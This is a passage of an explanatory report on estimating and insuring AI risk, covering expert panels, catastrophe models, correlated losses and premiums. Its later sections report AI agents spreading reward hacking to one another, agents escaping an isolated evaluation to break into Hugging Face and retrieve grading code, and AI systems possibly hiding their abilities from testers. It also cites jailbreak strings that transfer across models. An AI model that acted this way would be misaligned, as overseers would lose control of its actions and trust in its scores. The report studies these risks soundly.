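*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), which shares an author, Mario Fritz, with the previous study, tested simulated panels on questions with known answers. The researchers hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' scores. Panels built on two leading models missed by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the other agents' average score. When the researchers also hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, most of this accuracy disappeared, so the panels had been relying on relevant knowledge.

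Their stated ranges were less reliable, containing the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases. On the ransomware questions, simulated experts running on the same AI model differed by 2.4 points at first and by 0.5 points after seeing a summary of the panel's views. Panels running on different models still differed by 4.4 points, so a company that uses one model to simulate five experts gets something closer to one opinion than five.

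Lorenz and Fritz also reran the pilot. One simulated panel came, on average, within 5 points of the more worried human group, although the two human groups were 16.6 points apart. This match shows that a simulated panel can reproduce a human opinion, but it can't show which human group was right.

The ransomware study's most useful finding came from a badly worded question. The briefing stated that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that the payment is $550,000 when they do. Four of the five members of each simulated panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The question was about victims who pay, so their starting point was too low by a factor of 3.3. The researchers found the mistake by reading the panels' written reasoning. They reworded the question and ran it again, which brought one panel within 6% of the human median. Few organizers could call nine human experts back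 to answer a reworded question.

### How errors multiply

Suppose a model multiplies five estimates, and the true value of each could be anywhere from a third of the estimate to three times it. If every estimate is too low by a factor of three, the product is too low by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. If the errors are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, the combined size of equal, independent errors grows with the square root of their number, so the product is uncertain by a factor of 3^√5, or about 12.

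With a best estimate of $100 million a year, independent errors give a range of about $9 million to $1.2 billion. Errors that all lean the same way give a range of about $400,000 to $24 billion. (Probabilities near 100% have little room to rise, so the upper end is somewhat exaggerated for chains of likely steps.)

The simulated range for ransomware with the AI of 2025 runs from one-twelfth of its most likely value to 17 times that value. Five independent errors of this size would produce a range about that wide. Each run of the simulation takes all its values from one expert, so the range accounts for an expert who is pessimistic about everything, but not for a mistake that all the experts share.

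If testers fail to draw out an AI system's full abilities, or the system hides them, every factor that depends on its benchmark score will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect this uncertainty to outweigh any other in a larger model. Ziosi and colleagues observe that a frontier system's abilities also depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it, which a single score doesn't capture. The cyber models may overstate risk in other ways, because they assume that attackers can get around an AI system's safeguards and that defenders do not improve. The models also leave out routes to harm that nobody listed, which makes the total too low.

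Experts can apply the same method to AI catastrophe, where the steps have no baseline. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated probabilities for a chain of six conditions being met by 2070. He put the probability that advanced AI agents are feasible at 65%, that there are strong incentives to build them at 80%, that safe versions are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones at 40%, and that some of the unsafe ones seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage at 65%. Multiplying these gives a 13.5% chance of a trillion-dollar loss. Including the last two conditions, at 40% and 95%, gives about a 5% chance of permanent human disempowerment.

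Raising each of Carlsmith's first five probabilities by ten points gives an overall probability of 12%, and lowering each by ten points gives 1.8%. Few people could say with confidence which set of numbers is right. Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, raised his own overall estimate to over 10% in 2022.

### Combining experts who disagree

A panel's estimate also depends on the method used to combine its members' answers. Suppose three experts put the annual chance of an event causing $1 trillion in losses at 0.01%, 0.1% and 10%. The ordinary average is 3.4%, which gives an expected annual loss of about $34 billion. The median is 0.1%, which gives $1 billion. The geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is about 0.2%, which gives about $2.2 billion.

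The most worried expert's estimate almost entirely determines the ordinary average. The average is still the right choice if each expert is equally likely to be correct, because a one-in-three chance that the risk is 10% is a serious risk. The median makes more sense if extreme answers usually come from people who misunderstood the question, as two people did in the pilot. The cyber study's simulation weights every expert equally, so its mean behaves like the ordinary average.

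Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method that weights experts' judgments by how well they do on test questions. The experts first answer perhaps 10 or 20 questions from their field to which the organizer knows the answers and they do not. For each quantity, they give a low, a middle and a high value, which should have 5%, 50% and 95% chances, respectively, of exceeding the true value.

Over 20 questions, the truth should fall below a well-calibrated expert's low value about once, between the low and middle values about nine times, between the middle and high values about nine times, and above the high value about once. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Cooke multiplies it by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, so that experts can't get a high score by giving uselessly wide ranges. Experts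 whose calibration score falls below a cutoff can get zero weight.

Suppose 2, 8, 9 and 1 of the true answers fall in one expert's four intervals, for a calibration score of about 0.83. A second, overconfident expert has counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4 and scores about 0.006. If their ranges are equally narrow, the first expert gets over 99% of the weight. If the first expert then puts the annual chance of a billion-dollar AI incident at 1% and the second puts it at 10%, equal weights give an expected annual loss of $55 million, while Cooke's weights give about $11 million.

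The choice of weighting does not always matter this much. A 2019 study by Jonathan Bamber and colleagues used Cooke's method with 22 specialists to estimate how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. When Lorenz and Fritz compared the projections for 2050 under strong warming, the performance-weighted median was close to the equally weighted one.

### Questions with known answers for unprecedented harms

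Cooke's method needs calibration questions that resemble the real ones. For AI-assisted fraud or ransomware, an organizer could ask how many new software flaws attackers will exploit next quarter, how long the next large cloud outage will last, or how a new AI model will score on a benchmark. Murray and colleagues suggest predicting the results of uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with AI than without it. They also expect that one of their models could be checked against crime data, because it predicts a visible rise in ransomware attacks per gang once AI can solve all of BountyBench.

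For a catastrophe that has never happened, the closest available test questions for experts are about its early steps. An organizer could test how well an expert predicts AI capabilities, the failure rate of safeguards or how quickly companies give AI agents new permissions. These questions are a reasonable test of an expert's judgment about the first conditions in a chain like Carlsmith's, but a much weaker test for the later ones, such as whether a power-seeking AI system could defeat the people trying to stop it.

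Experts' estimates of small probabilities are especially hard to check. Among 1,000 independent events that an expert correctly calls 0.1% likely, about one should happen, so it takes thousands of forecasts to distinguish that expert from one who should have said 0.01%. For a trillion-dollar event, the difference between those two probabilities changes the expected loss by $900 million a year. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, squares the gap between the forecast and what happened. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.01% scores 0.00000001. Both are close to the perfect score of zero, although the forecasts imply expected losses of $10 billion and $100 million.

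### How far experts differ on catastrophe

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which gave specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-range questions) months to persuade each other. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI specialist put it at 3%. The debate did little to close the gap.

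In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment within 100 years. The wording of the question affected the estimates, much as vivid detail affected those of professional forecasters in 1982. The median was also 5% in a version with no time limit, but it was 10% when the question specified that humans would lose control of AI, even though loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome.

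Staff at Anthropic have given higher estimates, including Carlsmith's of over 10% and Dario Amodei's of 10% to 25%. The table converts each estimate to a constant annual chance and multiplies it by the same $1 trillion loss, which excludes any dollar value for extinction itself. Amodei gave no date for his range, so the table assumes 2100.

| Estimate | Stated chance | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|
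| Median superforecaster, 2022 | 0.38% by 2100 | $49 million |
| Median AI specialist, 2022 | 3% by 2100 | $390 million |
| Median AI researcher, 2023 | 5% within 100 years | $510 million |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Over 10% by 2070 | Over $2.2 billion |
| Amodei | 10% to 25%, undated | $1.4 billion to $3.9 billion |

The largest figure is 80 times the smallest. If Amodei meant the next ten years, his range would be $10 billion to $28 billion. A missing date can therefore change the figure as much as some expert disagreements do.

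All of these estimates would justify the $30 million safeguard if it eliminated the whole risk, but they cover AI from every developer. If five developers contribute equally, a safeguard at one of them removes about $10 million of risk a year on the superforecasters' estimate and $78 million on the specialists'. The safeguard is then worth buying only on the specialists' estimate.

In a newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about smaller disasters that might come sooner, using a three-round Delphi process in late 2025. On average, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if companies and governments added no new AI safeguards. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, and it fell to 12% if companies and governments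 took practical, cost-effective measures.

"Catastrophic" here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or an equally grave intangible harm. Hurricane Katrina alone cost more than $100 billion, so the financial threshold is much lower than the others. The tournament's threshold for catastrophe was about 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues put forecasting tournaments' estimates for 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, and much of the gap between those estimates and the ones here comes from the different definitions.

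A 21.5% chance over five years is about 4.7% a year. Multiplying that by $100 billion gives $4.7 billion a year, and multiplying it by $1 trillion gives $47 billion. The study's 95% confidence interval for this risk, 16.9% to 26.4%, seems narrow for such an uncertain subject. The interval measures how precisely the survey estimated the experts' average opinion, and that estimate can be precise even when the experts disagree widely.

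The 18 probabilities also can't be added together to get the overall risk. If each catastrophe had a 10% chance of happening within five years, the chance of at least one would be 85% if they were independent, but 10% if all 18 were descriptions of the same event. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated.

### Forecasters' track records

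Experts' forecasts of AI progress can be checked against what happened, and many have been too low. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it reached one in July 2025.

The tournament's specialists also underestimated AI progress, but by less than the superforecasters did. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, specialists had given the results that occurred an average chance of 24.6%, compared with 9.3% for superforecasters. Forecasters also underestimated progress in an earlier contest, which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned in 2021 and described in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). They expected the best AI score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to be about 12.7% by June 2022, and the actual score was about 50%.

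These errors were all in the same direction, which is when multiplying the estimates for each step distorts the result most. An expert who underestimates AI's abilities may do so at every step that depends on them. The record also weakens the argument for preferring superforecasters' low estimates of catastrophe because they are better forecasters in general. Weighting people by their accuracy on AI progress would favor the specialists, whose estimate in the table is eight times higher.

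These forecasts were about test scores, so they don't prove the most worried people right. Someone can be right about how capable AI will become and still be wrong about how much harm it will do.

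## Catastrophe models and losses that strike many policies at once

The ransomware model in the previous section estimates what one kind of attack costs the world in an average year. An insurer also needs to know how many of its own policies a single event would trigger. For hurricanes and earthquakes, insurers estimate this with a catastrophe model, which simulates many possible events against a list of insured exposures to produce a loss distribution.

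A catastrophe model has four parts. The event set is a catalog of possible events, each with a yearly frequency. For hurricanes, it contains thousands of simulated storms, each with a track and wind speeds. The exposure data list what the insurer covers, such as each building's location, construction and value. Vulnerability functions estimate the damage to each building from the strength of the event there. Policy terms determine how much of that damage the insurer pays for. If a storm does $60,000 of damage to a house and the owner pays the first $10,000, the insurer pays $50,000.

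The software makes this calculation for every house in the storm's path and adds up the payments. Like the FAIR software described earlier, it then simulates thousands of years. It randomly draws the storms that occur in each year and sorts the yearly totals into a loss curve. In 10,000 simulated years, the 51st largest total is the 1-in-200 loss. Because the same simulated storm hits many houses, modelers don't have to estimate how closely one house's losses follow another's.

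### CyberCube's six families of AI event

CyberCube, a company that sells cyber catastrophe models to insurers, published a framework for AI losses in 2026. In *AI Catastrophe Risk*, Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum argue that AI affects insurance in four ways: its design can create legal exposure, it can produce bad outputs or decisions, people can use it to do harm, and many companies can depend on the same piece of it. From these they derive six families of events.

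| Event family | What goes wrong | One of CyberCube's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information | Building or running the system breaks the law | Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement |
| Output generation failure | A person acts on bad information from an AI | Deloitte Australia's partial refund for a report with fabricated citations |
| Automated decision failure | An AI makes the bad decision itself | A lawsuit blaming UnitedHealth's algorithm for wrongful denials of care |
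| AI physical perils | A bad decision injures people or damages property | A $243 million verdict against Tesla over a fatal Autopilot crash |
| Adversarial exploitation | Attackers use AI or manipulate it | JadePuffer, a 2026 ransomware attack that an AI agent ran from start to finish |
| Supply chain and dependency failure | A shared model or service fails or disappears | The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 model |

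Most of these examples are single losses. In the sixth family, one event can reach every user of a model at once. Some events in the fifth can also spread widely, such as an AI-driven worm that moves through many companies, though a deepfake call targets only one. Such a widespread loss can occur even when nothing breaks. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after its release in June 2026, and the model did not return until July 1. An event set built only from outages and hacks would not have included a forced withdrawal.

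The framework provides categories for the event set but no frequencies or modeled losses. It also has no measure of an event's intensity, as wind speed is for a hurricane. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, point out that a flaw in a foundation model has no obvious scale of severity, so a modeler can't easily say that one flaw is twice as strong as another.

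Exposure is hard to observe. Laux and colleagues note that an outside scan can establish that a company uses Claude, but not what it uses Claude for. Scans work better for email because an email host does much the same job at every company, whereas an AI model may draft memos at one and approve payments at another. Hinton (2026) reports in *Microsoft's Email Outage Outlasted Common Waiting Periods* that the analytics firm Cyberwrite scanned 50,000 randomly chosen companies and found that Microsoft's Exchange Online handled mail at 50.1% of them. Insurers can ask customers directly how they use AI, but CyberCube expects even well-intentioned answers to be wrong or incomplete because that use changes so quickly.

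Vulnerability depends on the same missing facts. When its AI provider fails, a company can go back to having people answer the phone only if it kept its customer-service staff. No public damage curve relates the length of an AI outage, or the number of wrong decisions, to dollars lost.

Policy terms for AI are often unsettled, although they are normally the part of the model an insurer knows best, since it wrote them. CyberCube's report includes a grid of the six families against eleven types of policy, but leaves every square blank for each insurer to fill in. *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) reports that RAND Corporation researchers found most insurers had taken no stated position on whether their policies cover AI losses. Classifying the event can be just as awkward. CyberCube lists the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as an automated decision failure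 by OpenAI's agents, but Hugging Face experienced it as a break-in. A policy that covers only malicious attacks might pay for a break-in but not for an automated decision failure.

### How well cyber models have done

Cyber insurance is the closest test of whether catastrophe modeling can work for AI, because its modelers also deal with shared software, limited historical data and changing technology. Carrier Management (2023) summarized a comparison by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter of estimates from three vendors, CyberCube, Guidewire Cyence and Moody's RMS. The estimates ranged from $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion for the worldwide 1-in-200-year cyber loss, and from $5.5 billion to $24.4 billion for the 1-in-50-year loss. CyberCube's estimates tended to be the highest and Moody's RMS's the lowest, according to ProgramBusiness' *Cyber Models Put 1:200-Year Loss Event at Up to $33.4B*.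 The whole market then collected about $14 billion a year in premiums, so the estimates of the 1-in-200-year loss ranged from slightly more than one year's premiums to well over twice that amount.

Surprisingly, the models agree more closely about the rarer event. *Refocusing the lens*, Guy Carpenter's follow-up study, available in a copy from ICMIF, suggests one reason: in the most extreme events, so many companies suffer losses together that a company's industry and country matter less. For a smaller event, a modeler has to decide which companies escape. Closer agreement doesn't show that the models are accurate, because no 1-in-200 cyber loss has occurred to check them against. The range is also unstable. Insurance Insider's *Global 1-in-200-year cyber industry loss could hit $46bn* reports a later Guy Carpenter figure 38% above the previous year's.

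A smaller event tested the modelers' methods on July 19, 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and airlines canceled or delayed more than 7,000 flights. No catalog contained that event. Guy Carpenter's *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024) describes how the broker took the closest events in the vendors' catalogs, adjusted them for the software affected, the length of the outage and CrowdStrike's market share, and removed costs that an accident doesn't cause, such as ransom and forensic work.

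| Early estimate | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Guy Carpenter | $300 million to $1 billion | Insured loss |
| CyberCube | $400 million to $1.5 billion | Insured loss, including CrowdStrike's own insurance |
| Parametrix | $540 million to $1.08 billion | Insured loss of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft |
| Guidewire Cyence | $1 billion to $3 billion | Economic loss, insured or not |

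The estimates of insured losses overlap, though the top of CyberCube's range is nearly four times the bottom. Parametrix counted only 500 American companies, yet its minimum was higher than Guy Carpenter's for the whole world. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* explains that Parametrix reached its range by estimating $5.4 billion of direct losses and assuming that insurance would cover 10% to 20% of them.

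Losses seem to have been toward the low end of the modeled range or below it. Within three weeks, the insurer Beazley said its customers had reported only a small fraction as many incidents as after less prominent failures (Intelligent Insurer, *Beazley rides CrowdStrike easy street on below-par notifications*, 2024). A year later, people in the industry told Insurance Insider US that the financial impact had been negligible (*The legacy of CrowdStrike’s outage, one year on*). Yet *The US$50 billion claim keeping insurers awake*, Sellers's article on a 2025 conference, still put the loss at anywhere from several hundred million dollars to $1.5 billion. Even with claims data available, the public estimate was not much narrower than the one modelers had reached in the first two weeks.

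Estimates varied even more for a longer outage in November 2026, when Microsoft's email service failed. Claims Journal's *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (2026) reports that CyberCube thought insured losses would most likely be under $100 million. Kovrr, another modeling firm, estimated $300 million to $1.4 billion. Losses were hard to estimate partly because many policies pay only for losses after the first 8 or 12 hours. Microsoft's preliminary report put the outage at just under 24 hours, while CyberCube counted 18 hours of severe disruption and 38 hours in total. With a 12-hour waiting period, the insurer would owe for about 12, 6 or 26 hours, depending on which duration applied.

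All these estimates came after the event, when its cause and rough extent were known. An AI catastrophe model would have to estimate both the size and the frequency of losses beforehand. Policy terms can also make insured losses larger than modelers expect. The NotPetya malware of 2017 cost insurers more than $3 billion, mostly through policies written without cyberattacks in mind.

### A thousand policies and one upstream failure

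How often a shared failure occurs can matter far more than anything else in the model. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies to companies that use AI. Each policy has a $10 million limit and a 1% chance of a claim in a year, and every claim is for the full limit. The insurer expects ten claims a year, totaling $100 million.

If the claims are independent, their number follows a binomial distribution. The chance of more than 19 claims is about 0.3% and the chance of more than 18 is about 0.7%, so the 1-in-200 loss is 19 claims, or $190 million.

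Now suppose all 1,000 companies rely on one foundation model, and with probability q it fails in a way that triggers every policy. To keep each policy's total chance of a claim at 1%, the chance p of an ordinary claim in other years has to fall:

q + (1 − q) × p = 1%

| Yearly chance of upstream failure (q) | Ordinary claims in other years | Expected loss | 1-in-200 loss | Average of the worst 0.5% of years |
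|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | $100 million | $190 million | About $200 million |
| 0.4% | 6 | $100 million | $150 million | About $8 billion |
| 0.6% | 4 | $100 million | $10 billion | $10 billion |

At 0.4%, the failure is too rare to affect the 1-in-200 loss, which falls because there are fewer ordinary claims. At 0.6%, the probability of the failure alone exceeds the 0.5% threshold, and the 1-in-200 loss becomes the total of all the limits the insurer has sold. That loss would be many times the capital of an insurer that had prepared for the first case, and would bankrupt it. The last column, the conditional value at risk from the first section, changes much less, which shows that part of the jump comes from the regulatory measure and that the 0.4% portfolio was also unsafe.

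The insurer cannot reliably tell from its claims which case it is in. Counting whether it gets six ordinary claims a year or four would settle the question only if it knew that each policy's total chance of a claim was exactly 1%, and it has no way to know that. Until an upstream failure happens, its records contain only ordinary claims, and six a year is compatible with either value of q. Ten years without an upstream failure have a 96% chance if q is 0.4% and a 94% chance if q is 0.6%. Even if the rate never changed, the insurer would need more than 10,000 years of records to separate the two reliably. The choice between $150 million and $10 billion of capital therefore depends on a judgment about the AI provider.

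### Tail dependence and the Gaussian copula

Tail dependence is the tendency of extreme losses to occur together, even where ordinary losses look unrelated. For two policies, A and B, it is measured using the probability that B's losses exceed a high percentile of their distribution in a year when A's losses exceed the same percentile of theirs. The coefficient of tail dependence is the value this probability approaches as the percentile rises toward 100. A coefficient of zero means that the most extreme losses effectively stop coinciding.

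For the yes-or-no claims in the example, the comparable measure is the probability that B claims given that A has. It is 1% if claims are independent, 40% if q is 0.4% and 60% if q is 0.6%.

Insurers without a simulated storm to link their losses often use a copula. A copula describes how the percentile ranks of several losses move together, so an analyst can choose each loss's distribution separately and join them afterward. The Gaussian copula, a standard choice, converts each rank to a position on a bell curve and links the positions with a correlation between −1 and 1. With a correlation of 0.5, when one loss exceeds its 95th percentile, a second loss has a 24% chance of exceeding its own. That chance drops to 13% at the 99th percentile, 5% at the 99.9th and 2% at the 99.99th, and it approaches zero at still higher percentiles.

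This happens with any correlation below 1. If A's loss is six standard deviations above average and the correlation is 0.5, B's expected loss is three standard deviations above average, with a spread of about 0.87. B's loss has to exceed its expected value by three to match A's. If A's loss is ten standard deviations above average, B's has to exceed its expected value by five, but the spread is still 0.87, so a match is less likely.

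A Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.2 would give the portfolio a 1-in-200 loss of about $950 million, five times the figure for independent policies. Under the same model, however, a year in which at least half the policies claimed would still occur only about once in ten million years. Some other copulas, such as the Student t, keep their tail dependence. With a correlation of 0.5 and four degrees of freedom (a setting that controls how heavy the tails are), B's chance of matching A levels off at about 25% as losses become more extreme.

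Replacing the formula does not supply the missing information, however. An analyst who fitted any copula to the ordinary years in the example would find no correlation, because claims in those years are independent. With six claims a year, the fitted 1-in-200 loss would be about $130 million. Modeling the upstream failure explicitly is better, because the analyst at least has to write down a value for q.

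### Evidence that AI systems fail together

Reinsurance brokers say that shared models will produce linked losses. *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* (Bolivar) reports one such warning, and Lockton Re (2026) published another with Armilla, which sells AI insurance. These firms base their warnings on how the industry is built, and they have something to sell. Experiments offer more direct evidence, though none measured insured losses.

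*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of test results, when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

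Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since some wrong answers are easy to mistake for the right one. Two models that share a weakness also need not cause losses on the same day. If both tended to misread a certain lease clause, the losses would appear gradually as different law firms encountered it. For an insurer, this is closer to an uncertain claim rate shared by all its customers than to a single catastrophe. If the yearly rate is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5% for every policy in the portfolio, the expected loss is still $100 million, but the 1-in-200 loss rises from $190 million to about $250 million. That increase matters to the insurer, but the resulting loss is still far below $10 billion.

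Failures could cluster in time if they spread from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and rejecting the cheat did little to prevent this. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

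Multiplying the failure rates of agents tested one at a time would badly underestimate the chance that a whole team fails. But if all 256 agents work for one company, the insurer has one claim, possibly a much larger one, capped by the policy limit. The result would matter for accumulation if agents from different companies worked together, such as by negotiating contracts or placing orders, and adopted harmful behavior from one another. Vaid's experiments make that plausible but don't show how often it would cause financial losses.

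The attack on Hugging Face happened outside a laboratory's control. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, on computers that were supposed to be isolated. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, reached other OpenAI computers and eventually one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

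Treating those 700 agents as 700 independent chances of failure would have been a mistake, because each could build on what the others found. In another incident, on July 19, five agents used other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers and retrieve private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026).

For an insurer, though, the incident involved one operator and one main victim. California's November 2026 lawsuit over it has one defendant, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). Hugging Face is the more worrying part for accumulation because many companies download models from it. Attackers who wanted to plant a hidden flaw rather than read a scoring rule could have tried to reach them all. METR's findings make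 it hard to leave "agents compromise a shared supplier" out of an event set. They do not show how often it would happen, because agents get far more encouragement to hack in an evaluation of hacking skill than in an ordinary office.

### Different models, varied deployments and policy limits

The $10 billion figure probably overstates what one failure would cost the hypothetical insurer, because its customers may use different models, they use them for different purposes, and its policies protect it with more than a single limit.

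An outage or a bad update at one provider would usually leave the others working. An attack can work against more than one provider's models, but not equally well. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used openly available models to develop strings of text that defeat safety training, then tried them on commercial models. Success rates reached 84% against OpenAI's models of the time but only 2.1% against Anthropic's. Those models are now obsolete, and newer models make similar mistakes to one another, which gives some reason to expect less variation between providers now.

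Spreading customers across providers can raise an insurer's 1-in-200 loss even as it makes the insurer safer. Suppose each provider has a 0.2% chance a year of a failure that triggers all its users' policies. If all 1,000 customers use one provider, its failure would cost the insurer $10 billion, but that is rarer than 1 in 200, so the 1-in-200 loss is $170 million. If the customers are split equally among three such providers whose failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 0.6%. That is above the 0.5% threshold, so the 1-in-200 loss rises to about $3.4 billion. The insurer is safer because it would probably survive losing a third of its limits more easily than all of them, but its regulatory capital requirement, if based on the 1-in-200 loss, would be about twenty times higher.

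The CrowdStrike outage is the best evidence that varied deployments limit losses. Nearly 60% of Fortune 500 companies were CrowdStrike customers, yet Guy Carpenter estimated that the outage affected fewer than 1% of companies with cyber insurance worldwide. If an upstream failure with a 0.6% yearly chance reached only a tenth of the portfolio, the 1-in-200 loss would be roughly $1 billion. The Microsoft outage supports the same argument. CyberCube expected small losses because most businesses don't rely on email for critical transactions, and people had other ways to reach each other.

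This argument weakens as companies give AI systems more of the work that earns revenue. An assistant that drafts replies is like email, but an agent that takes orders and issues refunds handles transactions directly. Averages across companies also hide how concentrated the losses are. When Cyberwrite modeled a complete 24-hour email failure, companies with at least $1 billion of revenue made up 4% of the users it had identified but over 70% of the loss. An insurer with a few large customers on the same provider could therefore have a serious accumulation of losses even if most of its customers were unaffected.

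For the insurer, policy limits are the strongest of the three replies. They cap the loss at $10 billion, and a sub-limit for failures at a shared provider, like the one in Gen Re's example, would lower that cap. Leung and colleagues expect insurers to add such sub-limits, or to exclude these events altogether, before any government program appears. They found no public product that covers aggregation across insurers. The cap depends on the policy wording, however. If each customer held three kinds of policy with $10 million limits and all three paid, the maximum would be $30 billion.

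Policy limits and waiting periods leave part of the loss with customers. In Cyberwrite's email failure scenario, businesses lost $7.4 billion to $8.5 billion of income, and insurers paid $740 million to $850 million of it. *Microsoft outage costs likely to stay with businesses* (Bolivar, 2026) reports that the rating agency Morningstar DBRS expected policy terms to have a similar effect in the real Microsoft outage.

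## What premiums and bond prices reveal

Insurers and investors who buy bonds tied to AI disasters lose their own money if they misjudge the risk. Premiums and bond prices might therefore indicate the probability that models and expert panels can't supply. For a policy that pays either its full limit or nothing, the simplest way to estimate that probability is to divide the premium by the limit. If a company pays $191,000 a year for $10 million of cover, the implied annual chance of a claim is 1.9%.

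That is too high, because a premium pays for more than claims. Suppose the chance of a claim is 1%, so the expected loss is $100,000. The insurer adds 25% because it is unsure of its estimate. It also pays investors 10% a year for the capital it holds against bad years, and spends 30% of the premium on staff, commissions and taxes. The table applies these invented rates to the previous section's 1,000 policies, first with independent claims and then with a 0.6% yearly chance that one shared AI model triggers a claim on every policy.

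| Part of the premium | Independent claims | Shared AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Charge for doubt | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Cost of capital | $9,000 | $990,000 |
| Expenses | $57,000 | $478,000 |
| **Premium** | **$191,000** | **$1,593,000** |
| **Premium divided by limit** | **1.9%** | **15.9%** |

Each policy has the same 1% chance of a claim in both columns. The cost of capital differs because the insurer holds enough capital to survive a 1-in-200 year, and the shared model makes that year far worse. Few customers would pay $1.6 million for an expected payout of $100,000, so a real insurer would probably exclude failures of the shared model from coverage, leaving no price for that risk to study.

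A premium can also be too low. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that don't mention AI. Insurers had charged nothing specifically for that exposure, but that doesn't mean they had found the risk to be zero.

### What underwriters charge for doubt

Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, surveyed actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers about hypothetical risks. Experts agreed on the probability of some risks and disagreed widely on others, and the size of the loss was either known or uncertain. All three professions asked for higher premiums when the probability or the loss was unclear, and some respondents volunteered that they would rather not insure the vaguest risks.

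One actuary's notes show the adjustment for two risks, each with a 35% chance of a $100,000 loss. The actuary charged $35,000, the expected loss, for the risk with an agreed probability. For the one with a disputed probability, the actuary multiplied the expected loss by 1.25, wrote "Conf factor" beside the sum, and quoted $43,750.

Charges for uncertainty can accumulate inside one premium. An actuary recommends a price, an underwriter sets the final one, and a reinsurer charges for its share of the risk. Kunreuther and colleagues point out that the underwriter may not realize the actuary has already allowed for uncertainty. If all three add 25% in turn, the price nearly doubles.

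Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, tested whether the kind of uncertainty about a risk affects the price of insuring it. They asked American insurers to price cover for 1,000 homes, each of which would produce a $100,000 claim if a flood, hurricane or fire severely damaged it. Two modeling firms supplied the probability of damage. In one version both firms said 1%, in another both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, and in a third one firm said 0.5% and the other said 2%. The insurers left expenses and the cost of capital out of their quotes, so any difference in price between versions had to come from how they handled the probabilities.

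For a one-year policy, insurers asked for 25% to 30% more on average when the probability was unclear. They charged more when two firms disagreed about the probability than when both gave the same range, by 8.5% for floods and 13.9% for hurricanes. For fires, they charged 8.3% less when the firms disagreed, which Cabantous and colleagues attribute to insurers having plenty of data on house fires.

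Averaging may explain much of the 25% to 30% increase. An insurer that gives 0.5% and 2% equal weight expects a 1.25% chance of damage, so its fair premium is 25% higher than at 1%, even if it doesn't mind uncertainty. The comparison between disagreement and a shared range is cleaner, because both cases use the same two estimates.

Nobody can take the 25% from these experiments and subtract it from an AI premium. The quotes were hypothetical, and a competitor might undercut them in a real market. The modeling firms' estimates also differed by only a factor of four, whereas the estimates of AI catastrophe in the section on expert models differed by up to a factor of 80.

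### Which AI risks have a price

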